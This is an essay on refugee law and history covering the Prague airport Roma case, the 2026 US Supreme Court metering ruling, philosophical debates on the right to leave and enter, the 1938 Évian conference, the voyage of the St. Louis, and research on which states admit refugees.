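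This finding about customary law is hard to fault, since custom depends on what states do, and they routinely do this. It also suggests that the Prague operation was unusual mainly in being visible. An airline clerk who turns away a passenger for lack of a visa has the same effect, but the passenger is much less likely to find a government decision to challenge.

The Roma won on a different ground. The officers had refused almost 90 per cent of Roma passengers and 0.2 per cent of everyone else, and the judges declared this unlawful racial discrimination. But the ruling gave nobody a right to travel to Britain and ask for asylum. The government could have complied by being equally suspicious of all passengers, or by requiring visas from all Czechs, which it said it might have done anyway. Stracansky (2004), in *Ruling Gives Roma New Hope*, reported that the judgment was already legally redundant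 because the Czech Republic had joined the European Union. Czech Roma could now go to Britain as citizens of a member state, whether or not they were in danger.

Bingham did think states generally accept the principle that if a person has left their own country and asks for asylum at another state's frontier, that state should not reject them without looking into the claim. But the six Roma had reached Britain's frontier only in what he called "a highly metaphorical sense".

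### Mullin v. Al Otro Lado

In May 2016, US officials at a border crossing between Mexico and southern California faced more asylum seekers than they could handle, and told some of them to go back into Mexico and return at a set time. This practice, called metering, spread along the border, and officials soon stopped offering appointments. At first they often sent back people who had already stepped onto American soil. US Customs and Border Protection then decided that it had to process anyone who had crossed, so it moved officers to the boundary line to stop people from crossing.

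Al Otro Lado, a group that helps migrants, and thirteen asylum seekers challenged metering in court. The government ended metering in November 2021 after losing in a district court, but it kept appealing because it wanted to be able to use it again. On 25 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled for the government by six votes to three in *Mullin v. Al Otro Lado*.

The case depended on the meaning of "arrives in". Since 1996, American law has let any foreigner who is "physically present" in the country or who "arrives in the United States" apply for asylum. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, gave "arrives in" its everyday meaning, under which a guest who knocks at the front door has not arrived in the house, even if the owner has locked the door. He noted that other sections of the statute cover people who attempt to enter, so Congress knew how to mention attempts. The older law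 had let people apply "at a land border or port of entry", and Congress removed those words in 1996. Alito also relied on the presumption that American statutes do not apply abroad.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a dissent that Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, conceded that the majority might have the better argument if only the word "in" mattered. Her main objection was that its reading makes "arrives in" redundant, since everyone who has crossed the border is already "physically present". Alito accepted that the phrases overlapped. He suggested that Congress had added "arrives in" to match a fast-track removal procedure it created in the same law, so that it was clear people in that procedure could still seek asylum. Sotomayor replied that the law already made this clear in two other places. The government's own regulations also support her reading. Since 1998 they have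 defined an arriving alien as someone "coming or attempting to come into the United States".

The wording could support either reading, though Sotomayor's fits better with how officials had understood the law for two decades. The majority is less convincing about the effects of its ruling. Alito wrote that metering "merely delays" entry. According to the dissent, officers kept no record of the people they turned away. The department's own inspectors found that officers cited a lack of capacity whether or not there was one, and that at some ports the detention rooms were empty 80 per cent of the time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mullin v. Al Otro Lado* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, Mexican authorities and charities reportedly kept waiting lists, and American officers told the Mexicans how many people to send. But the ruling does not require a queue. The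 other side had warned that a future government might stop everyone at the border permanently, and Alito answered that somebody would quickly challenge such a policy. Sotomayor pointed out that the challenge would fail, because under the majority's rule the government owes nothing to people it keeps "one inch away from U. S. soil".

Relying on *Sale*, the 1993 decision about Haitians on the high seas, the majority also held that Article 33 of the 1951 Convention places no limits on what a state does to people outside its territory. Alito added that the Convention does not give refugees "a right to enter a nation at the time they prefer". Al Otro Lado needed to establish only a duty to inspect people at the gate and take their applications within a reasonable time, which is close to the principle that Lord Bingham thought states had generally accepted.

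Sotomayor presented American asylum law as a response to the *St. Louis*, the ship of Jewish refugees that Cuba, the United States and Canada turned away in 1939. According to Just Security's *Abandoning Principles*, a critical analysis of the ruling, the government could refuse the same passengers today if they came by bus.

Mexicans at the border who fear their own authorities are in the same position as the Roma in Prague. They cannot meet the refugee definition until they leave Mexico, and the officers stand on the border line. The inspectors found that officers generally did not ask people where they were from before sending them to another port, so some Mexicans had to travel through the country they were trying to leave.

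The ruling also rewards people who break the rules, because anyone who crosses the desert or the river illegally is "physically present" and can apply. Nehemiah Robinson foresaw this in a 1953 commentary on the Convention, which Bingham quoted. A refugee who gets past the frontier guards is safe, Robinson wrote, and "if he has not, it is his hard luck". The majority thought that criminal penalties and the danger of the journey would discourage illegal crossings, but some people tried anyway. The inspectors described a woman who crossed illegally after an officer on a bridge turned her away three times, and one couple drowned in the river after waiting a month in a camp.

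Congress could change the law. One bill listed by the Congressional Research Service would open centres abroad where people could apply as refugees, but would bar asylum for applicants from any Central American country with such a centre. Another would let the government close the border to some foreigners for as long as it thought necessary to gain control.

### Is the right to leave empty?

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the law is inconsistent here. Phillip Cole, a British political philosopher, made the best-known case that it is in *Philosophies of Exclusion* (2000). The core of the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

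1. Everyone has a right to leave their state.
2. States control almost all habitable land, so a person can leave one only by entering another.
3. A right is empty if everyone whose cooperation it requires is free to refuse.
4. So, unless the right to leave is empty, some state must have a duty to admit the person who leaves.

Cole thinks liberals must treat leaving and entering alike, so that a government needs grounds just as serious for keeping a foreigner out as for keeping a citizen in. The four steps do not establish this stronger claim, because they show at most that each person must have somewhere to go, which is compatible with most states refusing entry to most people.

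Defenders of the present law usually reject the third premise. They hold that the right to leave is a claim only against one's own state, which must not interfere, and that other states have promised nothing. David Miller, another British political philosopher, compared it in *Immigration: The Case for Limits* (2005) to the right to marry, which stops the government from forbidding a wedding but does not oblige anyone to accept a proposal. Miller accepted, however, that the right to leave would have no value if no state ever let foreigners in. The comparison holds only if most people who want to move can expect at least one state to admit them.

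Marques Pedro and Mindus think the two camps are describing different things. One camp sees a single physical movement across a border, in which nobody can leave one state without entering another. The other sees two legal events, an exit from one state and an entry into another, each with its own rules.

In *Free movement and the asymmetry between exit and entry*, Bauböck (2006) describes a person in a room with several double doors, each leading to another room with its own guard. The guard in the person's room hands over a key to all the doors on that side, but it does not fit the second door in each pair, which the neighbouring guards keep locked. Defenders of the asymmetry say the first guard has done everything required. That seems right, and it would be unfair to call this guard a jailer, but the person is still a prisoner. Bauböck argues that people value a right to leave because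 it lets them live as they choose and gives them some hold over those who govern them, and it does neither if they cannot actually leave.

The image supports Cole's conclusion better than it supports his criticism of the law on leaving. If the first guard has behaved properly, the complaint must be against the others, who have to justify a locked door even though none of them ordered the result they produced together.

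A right to leave still has some value without a destination. Sharp (2023), in *The Right to Emigrate*, imagines that Canada justly annexes the United States and then bans emigration. Canadians would have far more places to go than before, but the ban would seem wrong in the same way as a ban by the old, smaller Canada. Part of the point of leaving is to stop being ruled by a particular government, and more room inside its borders does not help with that. Sharp agrees that emigration is a "safety valve" for people whose states fail to protect their basic rights, but he thinks this view is incomplete because it cannot explain why Norway, which protects its citizens well, may not lock them in.

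The right to leave has more than one purpose, and these purposes have different implications for entry. A Norwegian whose government bans emigration has a complaint against Norway even if no other country would have admitted them. For someone whose own government is hunting them, the purpose of leaving is safety, which permission to leave does not provide unless another state lets them in.

### Walzer, Oberman and the right to refuse

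Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, gave the most influential defence of the right to refuse entry in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He argued that "immigration and emigration are morally asymmetrical". Citizens can sustain their shared political life only if they have some say over who joins, so controlling entry protects it. Banning exit holds people in by force, which in his view leaves no community worth protecting. Walzer also doubted that open borders would produce an open world, because he expected neighbourhoods to start controlling entry if states stopped.

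Bauböck supports the asymmetry with a different argument. Suppose that more than half the people of one democracy move to another within a short time and become the majority there. The country they left may suffer badly, but those who remain can still govern themselves. The country they enter must either deny them the vote, which leaves a minority ruling over a majority, or let them take over its politics. The argument is sound for a case this extreme, but Bauböck accepts that it doesn't support a state that turns away a few thousand people.

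Walzer made an exception for refugees. He thought that people who will be killed or persecuted if a state does not take them in have the strongest claim to admission, especially if that state helped to cause their flight or if they are persecuted for sharing its ideals. He supported granting asylum to those who arrive because a state would have to use force against helpless and desperate people to refuse them, and because their numbers are usually small enough to absorb. If the numbers grew too large, he thought, a state could choose among the victims.

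Both reasons are weaker than they look. At Prague Airport nobody needed to use force, because an officer refused permission and the airlines then declined to carry the passengers. This is partly why governments like to refuse people at a distance. If a state's duty shrinks as the number of refugees rises, it is also weakest in the worst emergencies. Walzer acknowledged this. He thought that the duty to help strangers could modify a state's control over admission but not replace it.

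*Immigration as a Human Right* (Oberman 2016) begins with the right to move freely inside a state, which human rights law already recognizes. According to Oberman, this right protects two interests. People need access to the full range of jobs, partners, religions and friendships when they make important decisions about their lives, and they need to meet others and see things for themselves to take part in politics. Both interests extend across borders, since the person someone loves or the policy someone wants to study may be abroad. Oberman concludes that people have a moral right to enter a foreign state and live there for as long as they like, though not automatically a right to its citizenship. A state may still restrict immigration if it has no other way to avoid severe harm to itself.

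Miller objects that people are entitled only to an adequate range of options, which a decent state of reasonable size can supply at home. Oberman replies that if an adequate range were enough, and Belgium offers one, the United States could cut itself into hundreds of Belgium-sized pieces and put razor wire around each, and Americans would have no complaint. Niño Arnaiz (2026), in *The right to freedom of movement*, tries to keep the adequate-range standard while explaining why people may still move freely inside their own country. On this account, states have power over everyone on their territory, so each must protect the autonomy of everyone there, including foreigners. A person's right to move is a claim against the state they live under, and it ends at that state's border.

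This explains why internal checkpoints trouble people more than passport control does. It does not fully answer Oberman, because an American confined by razor wire to one part of the country would still have an adequate range of options. If an adequate range is enough, Niño Arnaiz has to show why protecting autonomy requires access to the whole country.

The argument about options matters less for refugees than for other migrants. A person whose government is trying to kill them has no adequate range of options inside its borders, so they have a strong claim to go elsewhere even by Miller's standard. If Niño Arnaiz is right that people hold their freedom of movement against the state they live under, a refugee holds it against the persecutor, and some other state has to step in. Oberman's right would cover refugees too, but its exception for severe costs would let governments argue, as they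 often do, that too many people were coming. Walzer, Bauböck and Oberman disagree about almost all other migrants, but they all give refugees a strong claim to be admitted somewhere.

### Which state has to say yes

The Swiss jurist and diplomat Emer de Vattel addressed this problem in *The Law of Nations* (1758), which lawyers and statesmen consulted for more than a century. He argued that people banished by their country are still human, so they keep a right to live somewhere on earth. Lawyers of his time called a right perfect if its holder could insist that others respect it. Vattel held that the exile's right is perfect in general but imperfect against any particular country. An exile may ask to enter, but the nation decides whether it can admit them without harm to itself, and the exile must accept a refusal.

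Vattel thought that nations needed good reasons to refuse entry, such as land that could barely feed their own people, a contagious disease, or a real fear of disorder, and he warned them against refusing unfortunate people because of groundless fears. But he left each nation to judge its own reasons. Courts have tended to cite only the part that favours governments. In 1906 the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for the British Empire, cited Vattel for a state's right to keep out any foreigner and to expel even a friendly one "at pleasure". The House of Lords quoted this passage in the Prague case. Yet one of the two sections the Privy Council cited opens with the rule that no nation may, without good reason, refuse even permanent residence to someone driven from their country.

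Vattel's position is close to the law today, but it has a weakness. A right held against states in general can go unmet without any one state breaching a duty. Each may have an honest reason to refuse, or may assume that another will accept. Bingham noted that the six Roma were free to travel to some other country, but every other country could have told them the same.

Several rules could determine which state has a duty to a refugee. In Bauböck's story, the duty falls on the guard whose door the fugitive knocks at. For real refugees, he suggests considering which state is near, which is rich, which helped to cause the crisis, and where the person has family or cultural ties. These criteria are sensible but often favor different states. Someone fleeing Afghanistan is nearest to Iran or Pakistan, may have a brother in Germany, and could blame the Soviet Union or the United States for the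 wars. Without an authority to weigh the criteria and assign the case, each state can choose the criterion that exempts it.

Non-refoulement is a crude answer for people who have already arrived, because the state they are in has to keep them until another will take them. That gives governments a strong reason to make sure that refugees are still outside their territory when they ask for asylum. The officers at Prague Airport and on the Mexican border were there to do this.

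Hassan Al Kontar, a Syrian whose story Marques Pedro and Mindus tell, spent much of 2018 in an airport because he had no right to enter any country but his own. He had been working in the United Arab Emirates when the war began, lost his work permit, and would not go home because he feared conscription. The Emirates arrested him and sent him to Malaysia, which gave Syrians a tourist visa on arrival but did not let him out of Kuala Lumpur airport. Airlines refused to let him board. He got as far as Cambodia, which rejected his asylum claim and sent him back to Malaysia, which has never joined the Refugee Convention. He slept under a stairwell, and in October the Malaysian authorities arrested him for being in a restricted part of the airport. Volunteers had been trying to get him to Canada, and in late November the Canadian government admitted him as a permanent resident, though it had no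 more obligation to take him than any of the states that had refused.

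## The Évian conference and the voyage of the St. Louis

In the first half of 1938, about 550,000 Jews lived in Germany and newly annexed Austria, according to estimates collected by Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German website for history teachers. Most of them would soon need another state to take them in, as one eventually took in Hassan Al Kontar. Their own government was pushing them out, so their main problem was that they had no right to enter another country. That July, 32 governments met at Évian, a French spa town on Lake Geneva, to discuss the problem.

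### Pushed out and stripped of property

When Hitler took power in January 1933, about 523,000 Jews lived in Germany, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Jewish Refugees, 1933–1939*. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 took away their citizenship, and by 1938 about one in four had left. Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, which brought another 185,000 Jews under Nazi rule. The persecution then escalated quickly. The Institut für Zeitgeschichte's *List of Documents*, the contents list of a collection of sources on it, includes a regulation of 26 April that made Jews register their assets and an order of 1 June that Jews with previous convictions be interned in Buchenwald.

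The regime wanted Jews to leave but also wanted their property, so it charged an increasingly heavy emigration tax and limited how much money people could transfer out of German banks. Those who got out usually arrived poor, and poverty was a common reason for refusing a visa. American law excluded anyone likely to become a "public charge". The Leo Baeck Institute, an archive of German-Jewish history, points out that officials defended the US immigration quota by saying that Germans never filled it, even though this rule kept many impoverished Jews from qualifying.

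Bartrop (2018), in *The Evian Conference of 1938 and the Jewish Refugee Crisis*, retells a joke from 1938. A Jew asks a travel agent for a ticket out of the Reich, but the dozen countries the agent suggests are all closed or full. The agent then puts a globe on the desk and invites the customer to choose. The customer studies it and asks whether there is anything else. Chaim Weizmann, the president of the World Zionist Organization, had made the same point in 1936, when he told a British commission that for the Jews of Europe the world was divided into "places where they cannot live and places where they cannot enter".

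### An invitation that asked for very little

Less than two weeks after Germany annexed Austria, *State Department Release on Help for German Refugees* (Roosevelt, 1938) proposed a committee of governments to help "political refugees" emigrate. The US president assured governments that private organisations would pay for the emigration and that no country would have to admit more immigrants than its existing laws allowed.

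Roosevelt was under pressure at home to do something about the refugees. Przystanek Historia, a Polish history site, argues that an international conference was a way to calm American opinion without taking direct responsibility for them. This seems right, since the second assurance meant he would not have to ask Congress for anything.

Italy refused to take part. *The Ambassador in Italy (Phillips) to the Secretary of State* reports that the foreign minister, Galeazzo Ciano, said Italy could not help care for the enemies of Fascism or Nazism and cited its close association with Germany. Italy was a sovereign state, but its government did not want to protect people from its ally.

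Washington also worried that the plan would encourage other governments to force people out. The Romanian and Polish governments wanted to be rid of their own Jews, and *No support for Jews fleeing Nazi Germany at Evian conference* (Roscic, 2026) reports that they asked western countries to take them. That spring, the State Department had already told its envoy in Romania that it would be unfortunate if anyone saw the committee as an encouragement to create new refugees (Office of the Historian, *The Acting Secretary of State to the Minuter in Rumania (Gunther)*).

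According to Roscic, Britain and the United States agreed before the conference opened that the Americans would not mention Palestine, which Britain governed, and the British would not mention the unfilled American immigration quotas. The two governments thus avoided embarrassing each other over Palestine and the United States, the obvious places for refugees to go.

### Thirty-two delegations

The conference ran from 6 to 15 July 1938. Delegates in turn expressed sympathy and explained why their countries could do little. Many blamed unemployment, which was a real problem after years of depression. France said it had reached "the extreme point of saturation". The Netherlands and Switzerland offered only transit visas. Canada would take experienced farmers with their own capital, which ruled out nearly everyone, since the refugees were mostly town-dwellers whom Germany had robbed. Several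 South American delegates also asked for farmers. Australia's delegate, Thomas White, explained that his country had "no real racial problems" and did not want to import one.

These reasons were not equally bad. Germany's neighbours, unlike Australia and Canada, had already taken in many refugees. A conference sub-committee said, in a report quoted by Lernen aus der Geschichte, that these neighbours could not "at present be expected to add considerably to those numbers". The sub-committee also called the refugees' poverty "a major obstacle" to their settlement, but did not propose a way to make Germany stop impoverishing them.

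Some governments tightened their entry rules during the conference or soon after it. On 12 July the Argentine foreign ministry told its ambassadors not to issue visas to anyone unwelcome in their country of origin, which excluded refugees almost by definition. In August the head of the Swiss police for foreigners, Heinrich Rothmund, spoke to the German envoy about refugees whom Germany was pushing across the border. By November the two countries had agreed on marking Jews' passports, which let Swiss officials recognise the people they wanted to keep out.

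The British delegate, Lord Winterton, ruled out mass immigration to Palestine in his final speech. Britain mentioned Kenya as a possibility, but with conditions. By Roscic's account, a few Latin American countries, including Mexico and Colombia, promised to take several hundred refugees a year.

The American delegate, Myron Taylor, a businessman and friend of Roosevelt's, announced that the United States would now admit its full quota for Germany and Austria, 27,370 people a year, according to DocsTeach, the teaching site of the US National Archives. This was probably the most valuable commitment in practice that anyone made at Évian, and it required no change in the law. Roosevelt's assurance about existing laws was therefore less restrictive than it sounds, since governments could admit more people under the laws they already had. But about 300,000 people were on waiting lists for American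 visas.

The Dominican Republic made by far the largest offer, to take up to 100,000 refugees. Its dictator, Rafael Trujillo, had ordered a massacre of Haitians the year before and hoped to improve his reputation. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Dominican Republic Settlement Association* puts the number of Jews admitted between 1938 and 1945 at 645, though the country issued about 5,000 visas. An American Jewish charity paid for a settlement at Sosúa, on the north coast, and tried to turn city people into farmers. The Forward's *Tropical Refuge* says the settlement never held more than 500 refugees, with another 200 passing through, and blames the American government for not being more accommodating. The war and bureaucratic obstacles also kept the numbers down.

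### The resolution and the Intergovernmental Committee

The delegates adopted a resolution on 14 July, which Yad Vashem's *Decisions taken at the Evian Conference on Jewish Refugees, July 1938* (1938) reproduces in full. The resolution refers to "involuntary emigrants", never uses the word "Jew" and does not criticise Germany. The delegates wrote that the number of emigrants strained the economies of the receiving countries and might "hinder seriously the processes of appeasement in international relations".

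The delegates recommended that governments tell a new committee, in strict confidence, which immigrants they might accept under existing laws. They also said governments "should not assume any obligations" to pay for the emigration. They said they were persuaded that Germany would help by letting people leave in an orderly way with their property. They gave no reason for believing this, and German policy was the opposite.

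Two parts of the resolution were better. It asked governments to accept substitute papers when refugees could not get the usual official documents. This was sensible because the officials who issued those documents worked for the persecutor. The resolution also covered people who had not yet left Germany or Austria but had to emigrate because of their politics, religion or racial origin. In this respect its definition was wider than that of the 1951 Convention, which requires a refugee to be outside their own country. But the wider definition created no duty to admit anyone. Its main use was to let the committee negotiate with Germany about people who were still there.

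The new Intergovernmental Committee on Refugees had its office in London, with Winterton as chairman and George Rublee, an American lawyer, as director. Rublee had to persuade Germany to let emigrants keep some of their property and persuade other governments to take them. But few countries wanted penniless refugees, and Germany had little reason to make concessions while nobody was offering places.

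Early reports to Washington were discouraging. In *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*, Taylor described an August meeting at which he, Winterton and the French delegate, Henry Bérenger, agreed that almost all the Latin American governments were holding back. They thought many were even tightening their immigration rules, hoping for a better bargain when Rublee approached them. In a telegram of 1 September, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*, Taylor and Rublee (1938) reported that only the United States and the Dominican Republic had stated what they would contribute. Brazil, which had accepted a vice-chairmanship, now declined any responsibility. The committee's annual budget was to be $50,000.

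France told the committee in December that it would admit 10,000 refugees to its colonies if Britain and the United States did something comparable (JTA, *France Ready to Admit 10000 to Colonies*). Some American officials doubted that the committee should exist. Messersmith, in his letter *To Raymond H. Geist, Berlin*, thought that setting up a separate body was a mistake when governments could have supported the League of Nations' refugee commission.

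Rublee eventually reached Berlin. He told reporters he had held three talks with Hjalmar Schacht, then president of Germany's central bank, and nine with an official of the economics ministry. According to JTA's *Rublee Sees Great Alleviation in Plight of Reich Jews*, he came back with a document on what Germany was willing to do to make emigration "orderly instead of chaotic". He also believed that Germany would see no more anti-Jewish violence like that of November 1938. The committee had not achieved much before the outbreak of war ended most of its efforts.

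### What the Germans made of it

The Nazi party's newspaper, the *Völkischer Beobachter*, reported from Évian under the headline "No One Wants To Have Them". The article, translated in Jewish Virtual Library's *German Paper Ridicules Evian Conference* (1938), is gleeful and antisemitic, but its country-by-country list of excuses broadly matches other accounts. The reporter also noticed that Britain and France's reserve about taking more people had emboldened smaller countries to refuse openly.

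Hitler took up the same theme in a speech to the German parliament on 30 January 1939. He called it "a shameful spectacle" that the democracies were "oozing sympathy" but would not help, and argued that their excuses supported Germany's case (Hitler 1939, *On the Jewish Question*). He also threatened "the annihilation of the Jewish race in Europe" if there was another world war.

Public statements like these were propaganda, so a Foreign Ministry circular from the same week is better evidence of what officials wanted. The circular, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *The Jewish Question & German Foreign Policy* (1939), gives the aim of policy as the emigration of all Jews living in German territory. The ministry did not want them to go to a Jewish state in Palestine, which it thought would give them power in international affairs. It preferred them to be scattered and poor, because it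 expected poor immigrants to burden the host country and turn people there against Jews, which was "the best propaganda for Germany's policy towards the Jews". So the regime was making refugees harder to admit, even though it wanted other countries to admit them. The circular added that even for Germany the matter would not be over when the last Jew had left.

Roscic argues that Évian clearly signaled to Berlin that nobody would protect the Jews. The November pogroms, in which Nazis attacked Jews and burned synagogues across Germany and Austria, came four months later. The circular only partly supports this argument. Its author noted that every country at Évian had declined to take large numbers, and that nearly all had since sealed their borders. But in explaining why policy became more radical in 1938, the author gave more weight to the annexation of Austria and the Munich agreement, in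 which Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. Évian probably confirmed what the Nazi leaders already believed.

### Betrayal or foregone conclusion

The German author Jochen Thies subtitled his 2017 book on Évian "When the world betrayed the Jews" (in translation). Thies, quoted by Roscic, thinks Britain should have begun by offering to spread 120,000 to 150,000 people across its empire. Roosevelt could then have persuaded the American public to take about 200,000, and some South American governments might have followed.

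Bartrop thinks such criticism judges the conference by aims it never had. The delegates came to exchange information about their immigration policies, and they did so. The Holocaust had not begun in 1938, so nobody was meeting to save Jews from it. In the final chapter, *Evian*, Bartrop concludes that the priorities of the attending governments made any other outcome unlikely.

The state of American politics at the time supports Bartrop's argument. Only Congress could raise the quotas, and even after the November pogroms 71 per cent of Americans in one poll opposed changing them to admit more Jewish refugees, as the US Holocaust Memorial Museum reports. A bill to admit 20,000 refugee children failed in the Senate. A British offer therefore seems unlikely to have led to 200,000 American places.

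But a government's priorities explain its decision without excusing it. The delegates could not have foreseen Auschwitz, but they knew that Germany was taking Jews' property, citizenship and livelihoods. The United States and Britain could also have admitted more refugees earlier without passing new laws. The United States filled its combined German and Austrian quota for the first time in 1939, after years of leaving places unused, and Britain admitted about 10,000 unaccompanied children in 1938 and 1939 as an emergency measure.

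The claim that Évian closed the doors does not fit the emigration figures. holocaust.cz's *Jews and Jewish organisations under the swastika* gives these estimates for Germany without Austria:

| Year | Jewish emigrants |
|---|---|
| 1937 | 23,000 |
| 1938 | 40,000 |
| 1939 | 78,000 |
| 1940 | 15,000 |
| 1941 | 8,000 |

Nobody kept complete records, so the German National Library's *Jewish emigration* gives ranges for the number of Jews who left Germany: 33,000 to 40,000 in 1938 and 75,000 to 80,000 in 1939. Austria's Jews were leaving even faster. In October 1938 Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who ran their forced emigration, reported that 350 were leaving every day. By September 1939 about 117,000 had left.

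The Évian conference contributed little to the increase. The National Library attributes the largest wave to the November pogroms, which made far more people desperate to leave and some governments more willing to take them. By September 1939, about 95,000 Jews from Germany and Austria had emigrated to the United States, 75,000 to Central and South America, 60,000 to Palestine and 40,000 to Britain. More than 18,000 went to Shanghai, which had no passport controls.

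Demand rose much faster than the number of places. The American quota had 27,000 places a year, and by mid-1939 some 309,000 Jews from Germany, Austria and Czechoslovakia were seeking one, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. The last in that queue faced a wait of more than eleven years. Emigration collapsed after the war began, and Germany banned it in October 1941. By then about 163,000 Jews remained in Germany, and the Nazis murdered the vast majority of them.

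### The St. Louis

The *St. Louis* left Hamburg for Havana in May 1939 with 937 passengers, nearly all of them Jews. Most had applied for American visas and wanted to wait safely in Cuba until their turn came. But the Cuban government had cancelled their landing permits, and it let only 28 people ashore.

American officials would not admit the passengers ahead of others waiting for visas. According to Facing History & Ourselves' *The Voyage of the St. Louis*, every country in Latin America refused them within two days. Frederick Blair, the head of Canadian immigration, feared that other shiploads would follow and said the line "must be drawn somewhere". His prediction about later refugees did not show that Canada was unable to absorb 900 people.

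The ship turned back towards Europe on 6 June. During the crossing, Morris Troper, European director of the American Jewish Joint Distribution Committee, a relief charity, arranged with officials and other Jewish organisations for four countries to take the passengers. Belgium agreed on 10 June, the Netherlands two days later, and Britain and France took the rest. All four governments treated the refuge as temporary and did not let the passengers work, so relatives and Jewish charities had to support them.

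In 1996 the US Holocaust Memorial Museum began tracing what had happened to every passenger. These are its figures for landings and for deaths in the Holocaust:

| Country | Passengers landed | Died in the Holocaust |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 287 | 0 |
| France | 224 | 86 |
| Belgium | 214 | 84 |
| Netherlands | 181 | 84 |

One passenger in Britain died in an air raid. On the continent, 38 per cent of those who landed in France died, as did 39 per cent in Belgium and 46 per cent in the Netherlands. These rates are only roughly comparable because some people moved after landing. Nearly three-quarters of those who returned to Europe survived the Holocaust. Scott Miller, who worked on the project, told JTA in *Exploring 'Ship of the Damned'* that the findings challenged a popular belief that almost everyone on board had died.

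The passengers' safety also depended on whether Germany conquered the country that had admitted them. In June 1939 Brussels and Amsterdam seemed about as good as London, and passengers had little reason to care which list they were on. In May 1940 Germany invaded Belgium, the Netherlands and France. The Belgian and Dutch governments had not changed their minds about the refugees, but they no longer controlled the places where the refugees lived. The invasion trapped 532 of the 620 passengers who had returned to the continent, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Wartime Fate of the Passengers of the St. Louis*. Of these, 278 survived, some by hiding, some by escaping, and some through years of forced labour. The passengers in Britain were safer because Germany never conquered it, although Britain was not especially kind to them and interned some as enemy aliens.

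The Seligmann family, who had settled in Brussels, escaped by reaching other states in time. Belgian police arrested Siegfried Seligmann as an enemy alien during the invasion and sent him to a camp in southern France. His wife and daughter went to look for him, and French police interned them as well. The Vichy government, which ran the unoccupied south, still let some refugees emigrate. To leave, a family needed an American visa, a French exit visa, and transit visas from Spain and Portugal, which they could get only after booking a ship from Lisbon. The Seligmanns got these papers and reached New York on 3 December 1941.

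Julius Hermanns was held in some of the same camps but could not get the papers. In August 1942 the French authorities sent him to Drancy, a transit camp near Paris, and the Germans deported him to Auschwitz, where he died. Germany did not yet occupy southern France, and the Vichy government claimed to be sovereign, but it handed over a refugee whom France had admitted three years earlier.

Some refugees survived even where Germany or its allies were in control. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum describes one Jewish family who fled to Albania in 1939 and lived through the Italian and then the German occupation. Japan, which ruled Shanghai, confined the Jewish refugees there to one district in 1943. Although Japan had been Germany's formal ally since 1940, it did not take orders from Berlin and did not hand the refugees over, and most of them survived.

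## Why some states admit refugees and others refuse

The 32 governments at Évian decided separately, but most gave much the same answer. Having many sovereigns helps a fugitive only if they do not all refuse at once. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much this matters.

Suppose that 32 states decide independently whether to admit a particular person, and each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so. The probability that all of them refuse is 0.95^32, or about 19 per cent. Although each state is very likely to refuse, there is about an 81 per cent chance that at least one will admit the person.

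Now suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that all the states refuse, perhaps because of an economic depression or fear of the same powerful government. If each state's average chance of admitting the person is still 5 per cent, its chance in the other 30 per cent of cases must be 0.05/0.3, or about 17 per cent. In those cases at least one of the 32 states will almost certainly agree, so the person's overall chance of refuge is about 30 per cent.

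| Number of states | Chance of refuge if states decide independently | Chance of refuge if there is a 70% risk of joint refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% |
| 32 | 81% | 30% |
| 100 | 99% | 30% |

With 32 states, the person gets 1.6 offers on average in both columns. But when states refuse together, the person gets either no offers or about five, and can use only one. Adding more states then hardly improves the person's chance of refuge.

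In *Asylum Recognition Rates in Western Europe*, Neumayer (2005) compared how governments decided claims from the same countries of origin between 1980 and 1999. Their recognition rates differed substantially and did not converge. Neumayer calls this unfair, and it is, because two people fleeing the same police force could get opposite answers. But it also means that someone wrongly rejected by one government might be accepted by another, if they can get there.

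Governments also cooperate to keep people out. Venzor (2026) documents more than 300 migration agreements across five continents over 33 years, and attributes them partly to pressure from right-wing populist parties on mainstream governments in Western democracies. If such parties gain support in many countries at once, those countries' governments may all become less willing to admit refugees, even without consulting each other.

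### Refugees from rivals and allies

Refugees cost money, voters may resent them, and their home government may treat sheltering them as a hostile act. Political scientists have long suspected that governments are more willing to admit refugees despite these problems when they come from an enemy state, because admitting them embarrasses that state.

Jackson and Atkinson (2019), in *The Refugee of my Enemy is my Friend*, tested this on all pairs of countries from 1960 to 2006, using UNHCR's yearly refugee counts. They distinguished rivalries over territory, over influence and over ideology, meaning the merits of each side's political, economic or religious system. In an average year, the chance that one country accepted any refugees from another was 6.4 per cent across all pairs and 35.2 per cent between ideological rivals.

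That comparison is rough, because most countries produce no refugees in most years and rivals are often neighbours. The two researchers therefore used a statistical model that allowed for war and repression in the country of origin, shared borders, wealth, population and several other factors. Ideological rivalry still had a large effect, about as large as that of a shared border and much larger than that of joining the 1951 Convention. Rivalries over territory or influence had no clear effect. The result held when they left out the United States, all the major powers, or all neighbouring countries.

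The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Taken literally, the model implies that a state accepts more than 180 times as many refugees from an ideological rival as from a similar country that is not a rival. But the data included only 39 pairs of ideological rivals, and in 16 of them neither side ever accepted the other's refugees. Rivalry may help some people find refuge, but ideological rivals hosted just 1 per cent of the refugees in the data, and most refugees live in places they could reach on foot.

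*Refugees and rivals* (Moorthy and Brathwaite, 2019) also found that, between 1951 and 2008, countries tended to receive refugees from their rivals and were reluctant to accept them from neighbouring allies. *Rivalry, Ethnicity, and Asylum Admissions Worldwide* (Abdelaaty, 2020) examined the share of asylum claims that governments approve, which is a better measure of what officials want than the number of arrivals. Governments favoured people fleeing adversaries and people who shared the policymakers' ethnic identity, and were reluctant to accept refugees from friendly states.

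States are reluctant to admit refugees from allied countries. Accepting a refugee implies that the government they fled persecutes its people, and few governments want to imply that about a partner. Italy stayed away from the 1938 Évian Conference on refugees for a similar reason. This reluctance makes refuge harder to find for people whose persecutor has many allies.

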